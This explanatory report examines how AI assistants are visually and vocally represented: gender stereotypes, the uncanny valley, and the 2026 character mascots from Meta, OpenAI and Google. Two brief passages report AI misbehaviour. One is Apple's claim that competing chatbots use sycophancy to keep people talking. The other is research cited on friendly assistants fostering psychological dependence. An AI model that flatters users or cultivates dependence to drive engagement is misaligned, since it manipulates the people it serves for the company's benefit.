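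An audience member raised the harder problem that people cannot help anthropomorphising a computer once it talks. Neither speaker really answered this, because both expected speech to remain a niche tool. Shneiderman also predicted that social interfaces would not be the future of computing. The popularity of chatbots and voice assistants has proved him wrong, but it doesn't show whether these interfaces weaken users' sense of responsibility.

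### Stereotypes and female voices

One argument against human-like designs is that people stereotype a machine by the social group it resembles, that these stereotypes do harm, and that a design without a human figure prevents them. *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs* (Milford, Herger and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument against human-like medical AI. It cites the finding that people thought a long-haired robot better suited to housework and care than a short-haired one. Evidence for the first claim is mixed, since several large experiments found that a machine's apparent gender had little or no effect.

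*I'd Blush if I Could* (2019) made a related argument about harm to women in general. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published the report with EQUALS, a coalition that promotes women's digital skills. The title was Siri's standard reply to a sexist insult. By April 2019, Apple had changed the reply to a flat statement that Siri didn't know how to respond, but the report held that the assistant still responded submissively to abuse.

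UNESCO's central claim was that assistants that sound like young women and obey every command suggest that women are docile and eager to please, according to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*. It attributed the problem to a shortage of women on technical teams, UN News' *Are robots sexist?* reports. SC Magazine's *UNESCO releases set of recommendations designed to promote gender equality* says that UNESCO advised companies to stop making assistants female by default, to explore a neutral "machine gender" and to program assistants to discourage abuse.

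UNESCO criticised the names, voices and manners of assistants such as Siri and Amazon's Alexa, neither of which had a human face. A bank that replaced a woman's face with an orb but kept a female voice by default would still be open to the same criticism. UNESCO's concern was that these assistants would strengthen people's existing beliefs about women. The experiments on robots and avatars test whether people apply those beliefs to a machine, so UNESCO's claim needs a different kind of evidence.

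Some critics also doubt that removing signs of a social group is the right remedy. *Beyond the Command* (Wagman and Parks, 2021) discusses the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who compares robots without race, gender or class to "colour-blind" racism, in which people claim not to see race and so leave racial inequality unaddressed.

### High expectations and near-human faces

A human figure may widen the gap between what users expect of software and what it does, in manners as well as abilities. Trower attributes this view to Nass and Reeves, who had encouraged Microsoft to make Bob social. One Office character looked like Albert Einstein and sneezed when the user dismissed it. Trower thinks users found this rude, although they knew it was only an animation. Shneiderman argued more broadly that human-like designs blur the difference between what people and machines can do.

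This argument's strength depends on the system. If the mortgage assistant is as good as a senior adviser, giving it a senior adviser's face won't lead customers to expect too much of its advice. The face might even make them expect too little. For instance, they might not ask the assistant to compare a hundred loans in a few seconds.

The uncanny valley is a separate argument against human-like designs. Milford and colleagues think that making an AI indistinguishable from a person is so demanding that designers should stop trying. They write that human-like AIs have become more repulsive as they have improved, but this is too sweeping, because some experiments found that people trusted presenters more when they were more realistic. Even if the uncanny valley exists, it applies only to near-human figures, so it would give the bank a reason to reject a lifelike adviser but not a simple cartoon.

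### Trust, minds and misrepresentation

Gabriel and colleagues object to human-like assistants because people may trust them more than is warranted, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI objects to designs that suggest an AI has a mind. There is still little evidence that giving an AI a face makes people follow its wrong answers.

If a face implies that somebody is there when nobody is, the design is misleading even if it causes no such harm and the customer gets a good mortgage. This is part of what Shneiderman meant by deceiving users. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose work Wagman and Parks draw on, argues that people should treat machines as their own class of beings instead of turning them into ideal humans.

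One objection to avoiding faces is that people often know an on-screen character is only a character. People who used Bob, for example, did not think a dog was managing their bank account. A clear label might also correct a false impression without removing the face. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) argues that interface design relies too heavily on the metaphor of a human and proposes a range of other metaphors for language models, but it also points out that every metaphor is partial. Other designs can mislead too. An orb that slowly pulses while the system works might suggest breathing or thought, and a logo gives the customer almost no information about how the system reaches its answers.

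### One face for every user

A company that gives its AI a human face has to decide whose face to use. Milford and colleagues consider three ways to choose one for a medical AI. The first is to show every patient the same face. They illustrated this by having ChatGPT draw the face that research on trust seemed to recommend. The result was a smiling, brown-eyed Asian woman called "Prof. Dr Medical AI". They consider this approach insensitive to different cultures and much of the research behind it culturally biased.

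The second way is to match the face to the patient's age, gender and ethnicity. Patients might find this manipulative if they weren't asked first, and studies of human doctors disagree about whether a match increases trust. The third way is to let patients choose. Milford and colleagues worry that a patient who dressed the doctor as a clown might not take its advice seriously.

Microsoft had faced the same problem with the Office Assistant. Sinofsky recalls that everyone had an opinion about the character and that every major sales region wanted a say. The team showed candidate characters to people in shopping centres around the world. A board member with a ranching background chose a pink bunny, although colleagues had expected him to choose the big dog or the lion.

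Microsoft eventually offered a gallery that included a cat, a dog and a smiling dot. Its Japanese business asked for a female office worker. Many at headquarters thought the character was inappropriate, and Microsoft included her only in the Japanese version. For marketing purposes, the gallery also had what Sinofsky calls "a really boring Office logo", so users could already choose an abstract representation in 1997.

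Microsoft's gallery suggests that a company can respond to differences in taste by offering a choice of characters instead of removing them all. These differences would still matter if the characters weren't human-shaped. Milford and colleagues acknowledge that designers of a non-human figure would still have to decide whether to use one design for everybody, give each patient a different design or let patients choose.

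### Cost, delay and branding

Animated characters were hard to run on 1990s computers. Melinda French Gates, who worked on Bob, said that it needed a more powerful computer than most people had, according to The Hustle's *Why, though?* Limits on memory and disk space held Clippy to about two dozen animations. One commenter on Trower's article remembered the disk grinding and losing control of the computer while the character loaded.

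A talking face still takes extra work, even though computers are far faster now. Someone has to design it, keep its lips in time with the voice and test it in every country where the company sells the product. If the picture lags behind the speech, the face may seem worse than no face. A logo avoids this work. The company already owns it, customers already recognise it, and it fits on a watch as well as on a television.

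These would be sensible motives, but they are inferences from the drawbacks of human-like design, not reasons a particular company has given. Customers could not tell from looking at an orb why a bank chose it. The bank might worry about stereotypes, want to match its other branding, or have found that a face would delay the launch by three months.

### What Apple has said about Siri

Apple has been more open than many companies about what it wants its assistant to be. After it presented a new version of Siri in June 2026, its software chief, Craig Federighi, dismissed the idea of people using Siri as an AI girlfriend or boyfriend (Bonggolto, 2026, *Apple's upgraded Siri is built for business, won't be your AI girlfriend*). He said competing chatbots use "sycophancy" to keep people talking. When one tester tried to get around the new Siri's restrictions on sexual images, it announced that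 it was ending the conversation and accepted no more messages in that thread.

In September, Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, told the French programme *Clique* that Siri is "not designed to be your friend". He said the assistant would resist attempts to form a relationship with it, because people learn, grow and find happiness through human relationships, and Apple doesn't want to replace them (Blake, 2026, *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is 'Not Designed to Be Your Friend'*).

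In June, Max Weinbach, who had been testing the software, posted what he described as one of the first lines of Siri's prompt, the hidden instructions that guide the model's behaviour. The line describes Siri as software with no emotions, body, gender, nationality or personal history. Saleem (2026), in *Apple Reminds Siri AI That It's A Software*, guesses that Apple wanted to avoid controversies caused by biases in the model's training data.

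All of this concerns Siri's behaviour and persona. In the remarks these articles report, no Apple executive explains Siri's graphics. The news report *Cute AI mascots* (2026) links Ternus's comment to what it calls a more stripped-back and greyscale Siri, and contrasts this with the cuddly mascots of OpenAI and Meta, but the reporter makes that link, not Ternus. Apple could have given Siri the same businesslike manner and a cartoon face. The instruction about gender governs how Siri describes itself, and a user may still hear its voice as male or female.

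### Robots that look like animals

Takanori Shibata, the engineer who created Paro, a robotic baby seal used with dementia patients, has written that he chose a seal because few people know how a real one behaves. People who meet a robot cat or dog can compare it with real pets and notice what it gets wrong. This suggests that familiarity may raise expectations and cause disappointment even when a robot looks nothing like a person.

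Wagman and Parks report that other designers have used animal shapes to avoid the uncanny valley. Their examples of creature-like machines include Kismet, which Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the 1990s. Kismet has what looks like a face but is clearly a creature rather than a human. A non-humanoid design can therefore keep many of the cues that an orb lacks, including eyes and facial expressions. Designers who worry that people will grow attached to a machine may make the problem worse by giving it an appealing animal shape.

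### The case for an alien doctor

Milford and colleagues want medical AI to look non-human, an approach they call "xenomorphic", mainly to protect the relationship between doctor and patient. They argue that illness damages a person's sense of being whole, and that recovering it requires contact with other humans who can also fall ill and die. An AI can't provide that contact, however good its diagnoses are. If it looks like a doctor, patients may confuse their relationship with the AI and their relationship with the human doctor, and the two may start to compete.

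The medical AI they describe is far stranger than an orb. It might have a very large head, four arms, three eyes, no nose and scaly skin, and speak fluently in a voice that doesn't sound human. They reject abstract shapes, such as moving streams of light, because they think people interact best with something that has a physical or virtual body. They expect patients to get used to its alien appearance, much as people live alongside animals with beaks or eight legs.

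Milford and colleagues also hope that patients will form close bonds with it, as some do with therapy dogs, as long as patients don't mistake the bond for a relationship with a person. This puts them at odds with Ternus, who wants Siri to discourage relationships, and with anyone whose main objection to human-like AI is emotional attachment.

The proposal is a philosophical argument and includes no test on patients. It concedes that a vulnerable patient might see a monster, that people will probably credit the alien with a human-like mind, and that some patients may still use it instead of a doctor. It also cites evidence that people already use ChatGPT in place of doctors, although it doesn't look like one. This weakens the case for the alien, because it suggests that patients may turn to an AI for its convenience, whatever it looks like. The experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues drew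 on the proposal but did not show participants an alien. It tested a machine-like voice, which did not detectably change how often people followed an AI's diagnosis.

### The feminist case for non-anthropomorphic machines

Wagman and Parks start from an argument in feminist research on technology that machines are never politically neutral, because particular people design them for particular purposes. On this view, a designer creates a relationship between person and machine as well as a product. Human-like robots tend to reflect their makers' idea of an ideal human, and are rarely fat, dark-skinned or transgender. When such a machine also obeys every order, however rude, it presents a master-servant relationship as normal. Wagman and Parks connect this with the history of slavery and of women's clerical work.

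They therefore challenge designers to make machines that people can relate to as something other than a human, an animal, a tool or a slave. They allow human traits, but ask designers to consider which stereotypes those traits repeat. Their examples come from art. Kelly Dobson's *Blendie* is a blender that speeds up when a person growls at a higher pitch, so the person has to imitate the machine. Arthur Ganson's *Machine with Oil* endlessly pours oil over itself.

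Shneiderman also rejected human-like machines, but for nearly the opposite reason. He wanted people to stay in control of their tools, whereas Wagman and Parks question whether humans should control machines at all and ask what it would mean for a machine to have needs. Many readers will find that hard to accept for a mortgage assistant, but they could still accept the argument about stereotypes, which doesn't require the assistant to have needs. Replacing the assistant's face with an orb, however, would not satisfy Wagman and Parks if customers kept ordering it around.

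They also point out that a machine can be anthropomorphic without looking human, because even an animated geometric figure can move in a human way. Trower's example is Pixar's desk lamp, which has no face but seems elated when it bounces on a ball and crestfallen when the ball deflates. Wagman and Parks suspect that people may be unable to think of machines in entirely non-human terms, and they offer no design that solves the problem. If the bank's orb leans towards customers when they speak and droops when it can't help, its designers have brought back some of the human-like cues they removed with the face.

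## Do abstract and gender-neutral designs solve the problem?

Abstract and gender-neutral designs remove some gender cues, but people can still infer a gender from a name, voice, role or writing style. A bank could replace its AI adviser's face with an orb and find that many customers still call the adviser "she". Neutral designs can also seem colder, although the differences are often small.

### Assistants without a face

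Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri have no human face, and by 2021 all three would tell users that they had no gender. Siri compared itself to "cacti and certain species of fish". Amazon's guidelines gave Alexa a persona but no gender identity, and Apple told developers not to call Siri "he" or "she". Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, compared these claims with what users wrote. They collected 39,123 reviews and forum posts and used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant. Most of the pronouns missing from this table are "they" or "them":

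| Assistant and source | "She" or "her" | "He" or "him" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, Amazon reviews | 70% | 0% | 27% |
| Alexa, Google Play reviews | 77% | Under 1% | 20% |
| Alexa, Reddit posts | 75% | Under 1% | 20% |
| Google Assistant, Google Play reviews | 37% | 6% | 55% |
| Google Assistant, Reddit posts | 11% | 4% | 80% |
| Siri, Reddit posts | 81% | 6% | 11% |

Some of these figures, which Abercrombie and colleagues describe as shares of users, are actually shares of pronouns, so a reviewer who wrote "her" ten times was counted ten times. Users may also say "she" out of habit, as some people do with ships. Still, nobody had asked these users about gender, so they had no reason to guess what a researcher wanted to hear.

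The assistants' voices partly explain the pattern. Alexa had only a female voice, Google Assistant had one by default, and so did Siri in 17 of its 21 languages, including American English. But users mostly called Google Assistant "it" despite its female voice, which Abercrombie and colleagues attribute to its name. Human-like answers don't seem to explain why people said "she", since users personified Google Assistant least even though its answers were the most human-like. Two annotators judged 47% of its answers to personal questions human-like, compared with 22% of Alexa's and 12% of Siri's.

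Comparing three products that differ in many ways can't isolate the effect of a name. But if the name does matter this much, a bank that replaced its assistant's face with an orb but called the assistant "Sophie" would have kept a strong gender cue.

### The tendency to see chatbots as male

People see a chatbot with no voice or human name as male more often than female. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five studies with 1,552 people. In the first, participants watched a short video of ChatGPT at work, and 75% of those who had to choose between "male" and "female" chose "male".

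The tendency looks much weaker when people have a third option. In the second study, 93% of those who could answer "neutral" did so, 7% chose "male" and nobody chose "female". A forced choice shows which way people lean, but not whether they would have thought of the chatbot as a man if they hadn't been asked.

Wong and Kim also used a less direct method, asking 400 people to give ChatGPT a human first name and then say which gender they associated with the name. About 15% of the names were neither male nor female, and 81% of the rest were male. "Chad" was the most popular, perhaps because it sounds like "chat", but the male share was still 78% without names beginning with "Ch".

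The tendency to see ChatGPT as male reversed when people watched it give emotional support, with only 31% of them placing it on the male side of the scale. Wong and Kim suggest that people associate ChatGPT's usual abilities with competence, and competence with men. A faceless mortgage assistant might therefore seem slightly male because of its subject, as Pinelli and colleagues found for website chatbots in stereotypically male situations.

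People also perceive more recent chatbots as slightly masculine. In October 2026, for *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 Americans each held five short text conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Hidden instructions set how masculine or feminine the model should be, on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", participants rated the model 2.73 on average, just on the masculine side of the midpoint of 3.

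The models had instructions about gender, so the results don't measure how masculine or feminine they seem by default. Participants also knew that their task was to judge gender, which could have made them look for signs of it. Their explanations show that small cues were enough for them to perceive gender. One participant found a model with the "very feminine" instruction slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and reminded the participant of a husband or brother. Models with masculine instructions also seemed more masculine when they talked about sport than when they talked about relationships.

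Robots without human features may also seem more male than female. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, describes a robot that people gave mostly male or neutral names, with only 1% choosing a female one. But neutral wording can seem feminine. Japanese has several words for "I", some of which suggest the speaker's gender, and *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) tested them in ChatGPT. A supposedly neutral word made ChatGPT seem somewhat feminine, possibly because the word sounded polite.

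Invented names don't solve the problem either. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researcher Ashley Martin named an object "Miuu", which was meant to sound neutral, but people still assumed it was a "he" or a "she".

People who call an unmarked chatbot "male" when pressed may not apply the full stereotype to it, such as thinking it more competent. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, tested whether labels affect behaviour. They had 402 people play a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner, but both do better if both cooperate. The partners were labelled male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Does AI have a gender?*, people cooperated 58.6% of the time with partners labelled female and 39.7% with those labelled male, with the other two labels in between. These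 figures seem to combine human and AI partners, so the gap for AI alone may be different. They suggest that a neutral label can soften the effect of gender, so a company using one would avoid the disadvantage of a male label but give up the advantage of a female one.

### Voices between male and female

An assistant without a face may still need a voice. Q is a synthetic voice that its creators call the first genderless voice. Selina Sutton objected in *Gender Ambiguous, Not Genderless* (2020) that such voices are only ambiguous. Abercrombie and colleagues cite Sutton's work as evidence that people still hear an ambiguous voice as a man's or a woman's.

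The difference between "genderless" and "ambiguous" matters because an average can hide disagreement. Tolmeijer and colleagues chose a voice for an experiment because it had a rating of 58% male and 42% female. A voice could get that rating because everyone was unsure of the speaker's gender, or because just over half of listeners clearly heard a man and the rest clearly heard a woman. In the second case, every listener could still apply a stereotype. Faces can have the same problem. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, players disagreed about the gender of the AI managers.

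Images can also affect which gender people hear in a voice. Apple has a gender-neutral Siri voice called Quinn, and *How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) found that people tended to hear it as female, especially when they saw a portrait of a woman with it. If a bank paired a neutral voice with a woman's face, customers would probably perceive the assistant as female.

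Ambiguous voices seem to make people assign a gender less often. *Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments. In one, Torre and colleagues found that people were less inclined to assign a gender to a robot with an ambiguous voice, even when it had other stereotypically masculine or feminine features. In the other, people sketched the robot they imagined while hearing a voice, and they were less likely to draw a robot with a gender if the voice was ambiguous. Sutton's objection to the word "genderless" is therefore right, but ambiguous voices can still be useful.

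The effect on trust is less clear. Tolmeijer and colleagues detected no overall difference in trust between an ambiguous voice and male or female ones. Danielescu and colleagues surveyed 1,010 people about masculine, feminine and non-binary voices. Men tended to prefer the masculine voice and women the feminine one, while non-binary people gave the non-binary voice high ratings for trust and intelligence. That voice, called Sam, was developed with non-binary and transgender people. Its average pitch is 143 hertz, between the 115 and 220 hertz of the "male" and "female" voices in the early experiment with synthetic speech.

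Sam did badly in the experiment by De Cet and colleagues. They played six ambiguous voices to 222 people in Britain, with equal numbers of men, women and non-binary people. These were the average ratings of three of the voices on seven-point scales, where "comfort" covers words such as *warm*, *kind* and *friendly*:

| Voice | Trustworthiness | Comfort | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 3.72 | 2.55 | 1.84 |
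| Blue | 4.47 | 3.68 | 3.38 |
| Fable | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.42 |

The gap between Sam and Fable is very large for two voices in the same category. Fable had a British accent, which may have pleased British listeners, and it sounded far more natural. Designers therefore can't predict much about how warm or trustworthy a voice will seem from knowing that it is gender-ambiguous. Non-binary participants trusted the six voices less than men and women did, so a company can't assume that an ambiguous voice will please the people it is supposed to include. The experiment had no male or female voice for comparison, so it can't show whether ambiguity itself lowers trust.

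*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) found that people thought a gender-ambiguous voice sounded more robotic than either a masculine or a feminine one. The cause could be poor sound quality, since designers sometimes make such voices by shifting the pitch of an existing one. If so, better speech software could fix the problem.

Neutral faces may have less to correct, since Reina and colleagues found no detectable stereotyping even of their masculine and feminine ones.

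### Letting users choose

A company can also let users choose the voice. Apple announced in March 2021 that people setting up Siri would have to pick one, as UNESCO had recommended. This ends the female default, but users can still choose according to their stereotypes. Someone who expects men to know more about money could pick a male mortgage adviser and then trust it more.

The design team in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) faced this problem with an AI that helps to run events. It had a male voice, and a university staff member asked whether the team could offer a female one. The team worried that if two agents differed only in voice, gender would be the only basis for choosing between them. They proposed a second character with a different personality, but recognised that if the female character were warmer and more deferential, they would be building the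 stereotype into its behaviour as well as its voice.

Users may also choose a voice for reasons that have little to do with stereotypes. In the survey by Danielescu and colleagues, many people preferred a voice that matched their own gender, and between 23% and 36% had no preference. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* raises the less innocent possibility that someone might choose a timid voice to feel dominant.

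Data on which voices people pick can't separate these motives, and neither can comparing satisfaction, because people who chose a female voice may differ from those who didn't. A better test would let half the participants choose a voice and give the other half one at random, then compare people who ended up with the same voice. If the choosers gave more stereotyped ratings, choosing might have strengthened the stereotype, or people might have picked voices they already held stereotypes about. Asking all participants beforehand which voice they would prefer would help distinguish these two explanations.

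*A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) mentions an alternative: the assistant could pick a voice at random or switch between several. Over time, users would hear good advice about money in both men's and women's voices. But they might find the switching confusing, and a name or a role could still suggest a gender.

### Books, calculators and other non-human roles

Designers can also present the AI as something other than a person. Jung and colleagues compared chatbots based on five metaphors: a god, a human, an animal, a plant and a book. *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces* (Desai, Dubiel and Leiva, 2024) says that people in this study did not evaluate the human chatbot significantly differently from the non-human ones. It also says that people found the book chatbot less enjoyable and less engaging, but that it took less mental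 effort to use. The human metaphor may therefore have done better than the book on some measures without having a general advantage.

Desai and colleagues extended the idea to voices. They played recorded conversations between a user and an assistant called Z to 240 Americans who regularly used voice assistants. Z acted as either a doctor or a health encyclopedia in conversations about health, and as either a financial adviser or a calculator in those about finance. Every participant heard all four roles.

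| | Doctor | Encyclopedia | Financial adviser | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 5.43 | 5.32 | 5.27 | 5.26 |
| Likeability (out of 5) | 4.32 | 4.22 | 4.25 | 4.21 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.66 | 5.63 | 5.59 | 5.57 |
| Intelligence (out of 5) | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.43 | 4.40 |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant: people enjoyed the doctor slightly more than the encyclopedia and liked it slightly better. The researchers also report that, across health and finance combined, people trusted the human roles more than the non-human ones. That result deserves caution because the reported combined average for the non-human roles is 5.58, while the averages for the two topics give 5.60.

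These results suggest that a bank would lose almost nothing by presenting its assistant as a calculator, though Z didn't behave like an ordinary one. It spoke in full sentences, asked whether the user had a mortgage and suggested ways to reduce the cost of life insurance, much as the financial adviser did. The two may have had similar ratings because fluent conversation made both seem like people, whatever the label.

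Listeners' comments support this. All four roles used the same synthetic female voice with the same settings, yet one listener found the calculator's voice "more clinical and less friendly" and another heard "genuine care" in the adviser's. The scripts changed how the voice sounded to them. A company that replaces a face with an orb but lets its assistant say "I am here for you" keeps much of the impression of a human. The experiment provides no evidence about gender stereotypes, since Z sounded female throughout.

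### The cost in warmth

Abstract designs did worse in some direct comparisons. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, a functional avatar seemed colder and less competent at first than a human or caricatured one. But Abercrombie and colleagues cite a survey in which most people said they would prefer a robotic or gender-neutral voice to a recognisably male or female one, though stated preferences may not predict what people enjoy using.

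A less human design may make financial advice more persuasive. Desai and colleagues describe an experiment by Hodge, Mendoza and Sinha in which investors were more likely to follow an automated adviser's recommendations when the adviser was less human-like. This helps customers when the recommendations are good, but an abstract design would worsen over-reliance on bad ones, contrary to what its supporters expect.

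### A test for design teams

The bank could settle much of this for its own product by varying the representation while keeping the name, the layout and the wording of the answers the same. It would randomly assign volunteers to an orb, a cartoon adviser, a lifelike woman or a lifelike man, using several pictures of each kind so that the result didn't depend on one odd picture. The first round would use text only, and a second could compare male, female and ambiguous voices of equal sound quality.

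The volunteers would work through invented mortgage cases in which the bank knew the best choice. The assistant would deliberately give some wrong answers, which real customers shouldn't receive about real loans. For each design, the team would record how often people followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones. A design that raised both rates might only make people more likely to agree with the assistant.

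After the decisions, people would rate the assistant's warmth and competence. The team would ask what gender it seemed to have only after those ratings, because asking earlier could make people think about gender. "None" has to be one of the options, because including it changed the answers about ChatGPT so much. The team could also ask people to describe the assistant in a sentence and count the pronouns they use.

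The test would need a fairly large sample. If the shares of people who follow a wrong answer with two designs are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, the bank would need about 385 people per design if each person saw one wrong answer. Several wrong answers per person would reduce that number, though not in proportion, because some people accept nearly everything. The team should decide in advance which results would count in favour of each design:

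| Design | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Orb | People follow fewer wrong answers than with a face, and about as many right ones |
| Cartoon adviser | People find it warmer than the orb and follow no more wrong answers |
| Lifelike adviser | People follow more right answers and no more wrong ones, and treat the male and female versions alike |
| Ambiguous voice | Fewer people name a gender, and the voice seems as warm and competent as the others |
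| User's choice | People who choose a design judge its answers at least as well as people who get the same design at random |

If people rated the man more competent than the woman or followed his answers more often, the bank would have evidence that a stereotype affects its own customers. It would then need to check whether the orb removed the problem, since people might treat it like the man. If all the designs performed about equally, and the sample was large enough to rule out differences that mattered, the bank could reasonably choose the cheapest.

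## Why do some companies still give their AI a face?

In autumn 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Google all launched AI products that can appear as a character. The argument for doing so is that faces are familiar, so a friendly character might make software easier to approach for the many people who are uneasy about letting it read their email or spend their money. There is some evidence that cute faces raise trust, but little that they help people decide when trust is justified.

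### Muse, Dots and Live Avatar

On 8 September, Meta announced Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks such as sending emails, booking travel and shopping. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse looked much like a text thread at launch, and users could name it, create an avatar for it and customise how it communicated.

Meta later added a mascot called Jolly. Sataua's *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (2026) describes it as fuzzy with rosy cheeks. *AI开始“要脸”了* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says Jolly is beige with round black eyes and a slight smile, and that users can talk to their character in live video. Mark Zuckerberg's own Muse, Agrippa, wears a toga and a laurel wreath. On 5 November, Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced voice and "expressive avatars" for the app.

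Muse also has a small body. Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) describes Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device with a touchscreen and a fingerprint sensor that wakes the agent. It is the first product from a studio that two former Apple designers, Alan Dye and Billy Sorrentino, built at Meta.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, agents that can appear as colourful characters with berets, bow ties or glasses. Users don't have to choose a character or a name.

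Google's Live Avatar, announced on 24 September, is meant for businesses. It combines speech from the Gemini 3.8 Live model with video generated during the conversation. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars* that the avatar's lips and expressions adapt as it switches between 97 languages, and that it can look things up or use other software while it talks. A hotel could use it to check guests in, and a bank could put it beside its mortgage assistant.

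### What the companies say about their designs

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) does not mention a face. It argues that anyone can use Muse without technical experience because talking to it works like messaging another person. That is a reason to build an agent people can talk to, but it doesn't explain why the agent would need a face, since people message one another without seeing one. Meta did not answer Fortune's questions about Jolly's design.

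OpenAI told Fortune that its designers wanted something approachable that wouldn't get in the way of work. They tried abstract shapes and recognisable objects before settling on a flexible set of shapes, colours and accessories. The company also said that distinct names and appearances help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace, and that animation lets users see when an agent is working. These are real needs for someone who runs five agents at once, although five orbs of different colours could meet them too.

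Google gives Gemini a face to engage users. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*, Chang and Zheng (2026) write that the product gives Gemini a "near real-time visual presence". According to McNeal, Google intends it for "engaging customer service" and "interactive walkthroughs".

### Easier conversation

Supporters of mascots argue that a character gives people something to talk to. Walker, in *POV*, links the new mascots to the human habit of seeing faces in everything, and thinks they make AI friendlier and easier to interact with. Walker is chief creative officer of the design studio Buck, and design studios benefit when companies want characters. 凤凰网 quotes an unattributed complaint that it always feels odd to talk to a company logo or an abstract entity.

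Some of the experiments support this. Cao and colleagues, for example, found that human and caricatured avatars improve first impressions, but a good first impression doesn't mean that people get more done.

A talking figure might also help people who find reading or typing difficult, though most of that benefit would come from the voice, which an orb can have too. The figure itself could help people with hearing loss, many of whom watch a speaker's lips, but only if its lip movements closely match the sounds. Slightly wrong movements could mislead a lip-reader more than no lips would, so a bank would need to test the figure with the customers it hoped to help.

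### Comfort in handing over accounts and tasks

An agent is useful only if people give it access to their accounts, and many are reluctant. Sataua cites a Vogue Business survey in which 72% of respondents said they would not share their card details. Only 31% would let an AI agent shop for them, even if it understood their taste.

The best argument for a friendly face is that some of this reluctance is misplaced. Meta says that Muse asks before it sends an email or buys anything, and that payments can go through a one-time card number that hides the real one. A separate program called the Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. If these safeguards work, someone who avoids Muse only because AI agents feel alien is missing a useful service. A character that persuaded them to try it would bring their trust closer to the level that the safeguards justify.

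However, Jolly would look just as friendly if Muse had no safeguards. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Fortune that consumers may assume that an agent with a cute character is also safe and trustworthy, before they have had much chance to judge its work. The request for approval before a purchase is better evidence, because users can check whether it appears.

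CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. *What Meta Got Right With Muse* (Polat, 2026) argues that none of Muse's main abilities were new and attributes its success to its design, marketing and advertising-based business model. Polat is a product designer and may be inclined to credit design. Muse is also free for most uses, and Meta could promote it to an enormous existing audience. The number of accounts doesn't show how much Jolly contributed, because there is no version without the avatar to compare it with.

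### Company, and the value of a mascot to its owner

Some people want an AI to keep them company, and a character with a face, a name and a memory of past conversations may do that better than a blank text box. In research cited by 凤凰网, users kept returning to a friendly assistant more than to a professional one, because it made them feel cared for and that feeling led to psychological dependence. The effect was stronger when people faced difficult decisions, which for most customers include choosing a mortgage.

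According to the commentary, this research compared manners, not faces, and measured continued use, which benefits the company. A lonely user may be glad of the attention, but continued use doesn't show that the user is better off. Apple's chief executive drew the opposite conclusion about Siri, saying it is not designed to be anyone's friend.

Mascots also have a commercial use. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and often criticises AI companies, told Fortune that Jolly is "entirely marketing". Joseph, less critically, said it is easier to ask whether someone has met Dots than to explain what an AI agent is. Spotify and GitHub posted their own versions of Jolly when they announced that their services would work with Muse. 凤凰网 reports that Meta plans to take a small fee from the purchases Muse arranges, so Meta would earn more if the character made people more willing to let Muse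 shop for them.

A company can make an agent seem like a person without giving it a face. In September, Manus, another AI company, launched an agent service called Cue. Its agents have no faces, but each has its own email address, phone number and digital wallet. Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, has called Cue a "person" and thinks an agent with all of these might deserve the word. Such an agent could seem more human to a customer on the phone than Jolly does to someone looking at it.

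### Cuteness as a middle course

A cartoon creature such as Jolly avoids some of the drawbacks of both an orb, which can seem cold, and a lifelike figure, which can unsettle people. Dent (2026) calls Live Avatar's figures "creepy" in the headline *Google adds creepy avatars to Gemini 3.8 live's agents*, though this is one journalist's reaction and not a measurement. Nobody is likely to mistake Jolly for an almost-human face.

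Cute characters borrow from the baby schema, a set of infant features that adults tend to find appealing, such as large eyes, a round head or face and a small nose. People also judge character from these features. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, cite research showing that courts find babyfaced defendants guilty less often, which suggests that such impressions may have little to do with the facts.

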